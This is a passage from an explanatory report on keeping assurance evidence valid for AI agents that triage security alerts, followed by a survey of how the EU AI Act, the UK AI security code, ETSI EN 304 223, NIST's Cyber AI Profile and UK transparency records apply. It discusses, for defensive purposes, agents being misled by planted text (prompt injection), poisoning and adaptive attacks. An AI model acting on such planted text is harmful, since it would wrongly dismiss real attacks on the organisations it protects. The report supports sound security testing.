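The evidence in an assurance case applies to the system the testers attacked. The Australian Signals Directorate cautions that current security evaluations of agents may be sensitive to small changes in meaning, vary between scenarios and only partly reflect real conditions. Even a small edit to the system can therefore affect whether the evidence still applies.

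| Change | How it can undermine the evidence | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The model judges the same alert differently, or believes different planted text | All tests that involve the model |
| Prompt | The balance between closing and escalating shifts | Ordinary attacks, harmless alerts and planted text |
| Log format | A field disappears, gets cut short or ends up under a trusted label | Markers sent through the pipeline, then attacks of every type |
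| Tool or permission | Searches fail quietly, or the agent gains a new source of text or a new action | Failed searches, planted text and forbidden actions |
| Detection rule | Alerts arrive that no test covered, or a familiar attack raises different alerts | The attacks that the rule covers, and floods that trigger it |

Updates to reference data need the comparison of old and new decisions described earlier.

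Some changes happen without any action by the SOC. A company that supplies a model over the internet may update it, and a software supplier may rename a log field. The SOC should fix the model version by contract where it can. It should also run a small set of known attacks every day, which can reveal an unannounced change but doesn't replace the full tests. At the agent AIDA's price of $0.11 per alert, running 149 attacks would cost about $16 a day.

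Teams will be tempted to skip the full tests because they are expensive. At the same price, the test with revised planted text could cost about $82,000 for ten types of attack. A sensible compromise is to collect routine changes and release them together every few months. If a fix is urgent, the SOC can install it and move the system back to advising until the tests are complete.

Evidence also becomes outdated even when nothing in the SOC changes. A system that withstood the strongest attacking model available in March may fail against a new one in September. The example case therefore expires after six months, and the adaptive test should use a current attacking model each time.

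### What laws and standards require

Most of the relevant rules deal with the AI's security, meaning whether someone can tamper with it, and fewer deal with the quality of its decisions. A system that nobody can manipulate may still dismiss 40% of attacks through ordinary mistakes. Planted text involves both problems because it uses a security weakness to cause a wrong decision.

The documents most likely to come up are the European Union's AI Act, the British government's code of practice for AI security, the baseline standard from the European standards body ETSI, NIST's Cyber AI Profile and Britain's algorithmic transparency records.

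| Document | Status in October 2026 | Security of the AI | Quality of decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 15 | Law, but its duties start in December 2027 at the earliest, and only for high-risk systems | Yes | Yes, without a fixed pass mark |
| UK code of practice | Voluntary | Yes | Only indirectly |
| ETSI EN 304 223 | A published standard, voluntary unless a law or contract requires it | Yes | Only indirectly |
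| NIST Cyber AI Profile | Voluntary, with a preliminary draft published in December 2025 | Yes | Guidance on using AI for defence, without a pass mark |
| UK transparency records | Required of central government departments | No | No, only a public description |

The AI Act imposes its strictest duties on systems it classifies as high-risk, either because Annex III lists the use or because the AI is part of a regulated product under Annex I. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, postponed those duties to 2 December 2027 for Annex III and 2 August 2028 for Annex I, citing late technical standards as one reason. No SOC has to comply with Article 15 yet, and many will never have to.

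One entry in Annex III covers safety components of critical infrastructure, such as water and electricity supply. Under Recital 55, reproduced in ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 55 Classification of high-risk AI systems in critical infrastructure*, components intended solely for cybersecurity should not count. A system that only sorts alerts at a water company should therefore be exempt. But a recital helps to interpret a law and cannot override its articles. The July regulation also added that AI systems count as safety components if their failure would endanger health and safety. A response system that can cut off a pumping station's controls might therefore qualify, and its owner should get legal advice before relying on the recital.

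Annex III also classes AI as high-risk if it allocates tasks to workers based on their individual behaviour or personal traits. A staffing system that sends difficult alerts to the analysts with the best records may fall under that entry, but a system that only ranks alerts does not.

Where the duties do apply, the European Commission's *Article 15* page lists requirements close to the tests described here. A high-risk system must perform consistently throughout its life, resist outsiders' attempts to change its outputs, and, where appropriate, include measures against poisoned training data and inputs designed to cause mistakes. If it keeps learning in use, its developers must reduce the risk that biased outputs affect its later inputs, as can happen when closures become training labels. The provider must also declare the system's accuracy and the metrics used. Article 15 doesn't specify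 those metrics, so a buyer should ask for the miss rate for each type of attack instead of accepting overall accuracy. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* also identifies shortcomings in the Act's provisions on robustness and cybersecurity.

The Act is less strict about changes than an assurance case has to be. A high-risk system already on the market when the Act's duties start has to meet them only if its design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed. A new log format may not count as a significant change under the Act, but it can still make the test results invalid.

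A certificate can also cover less than a buyer assumes. Under the European Commission's *Recital 77*, a high-risk product that meets the EU's cybersecurity rules for digital products also satisfies the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements, but it still has to meet the Act's requirements on accuracy and robustness.

Britain's code has thirteen principles and covers threats such as poisoning, evasion and prompt injection. It became the basis for ETSI's technical specification TS 104 223, and ETSI has since published baseline requirements as a European Standard, EN 304 223. Sotiropoulos's *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* can help organisations design test scenarios, but it doesn't tell them how to verify that they conform. He leaves that to standards bodies and certifiers. When a supplier says it follows the code, there is therefore still reason to ask for its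 test results.

NIST's draft profile adapts its general cybersecurity framework to AI. It covers securing AI systems, using AI in cyber defence, and resisting attacks that use AI. A SOC can use it to check for gaps in its plans, but following it would not show that a system has a particular miss rate.

The transparency rules apply to public bodies, so they matter to a regulator but not to a company's SOC. Under the *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* (2023), a public body publishes a description of any tool that significantly influences decisions with a public effect or deals directly with the public. An AI system that decides which breach reports to investigate would almost certainly be in scope. The guidance requires records from central government departments and encourages them elsewhere in the public sector. There is a stated intention to widen the requirement, so a regulator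 outside a department should check whether it is now covered. The record is due when the body pilots or deploys the tool, so a trial on real reports may already require one.

Publishing too much could help companies play down their breaches. The ICO's description of its inbox classifier gives the 80% threshold, which is harmless when the worst outcome is a wrong automatic reply. The equivalent details for breach triage could show a company which words keep a report below the threshold. Under the guidance, a body can leave out such details, and a partly redacted record is better than none. According to the same guidance, secrecy is a weak defence, and a tool that becomes vulnerable once its record is public probably has flaws that need fixing anyway. A regulator could reasonably publish what the system decides, who reviews its decisions and how often it audits closed reports, while withholding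 the exact thresholds and the criteria for choosing audits.
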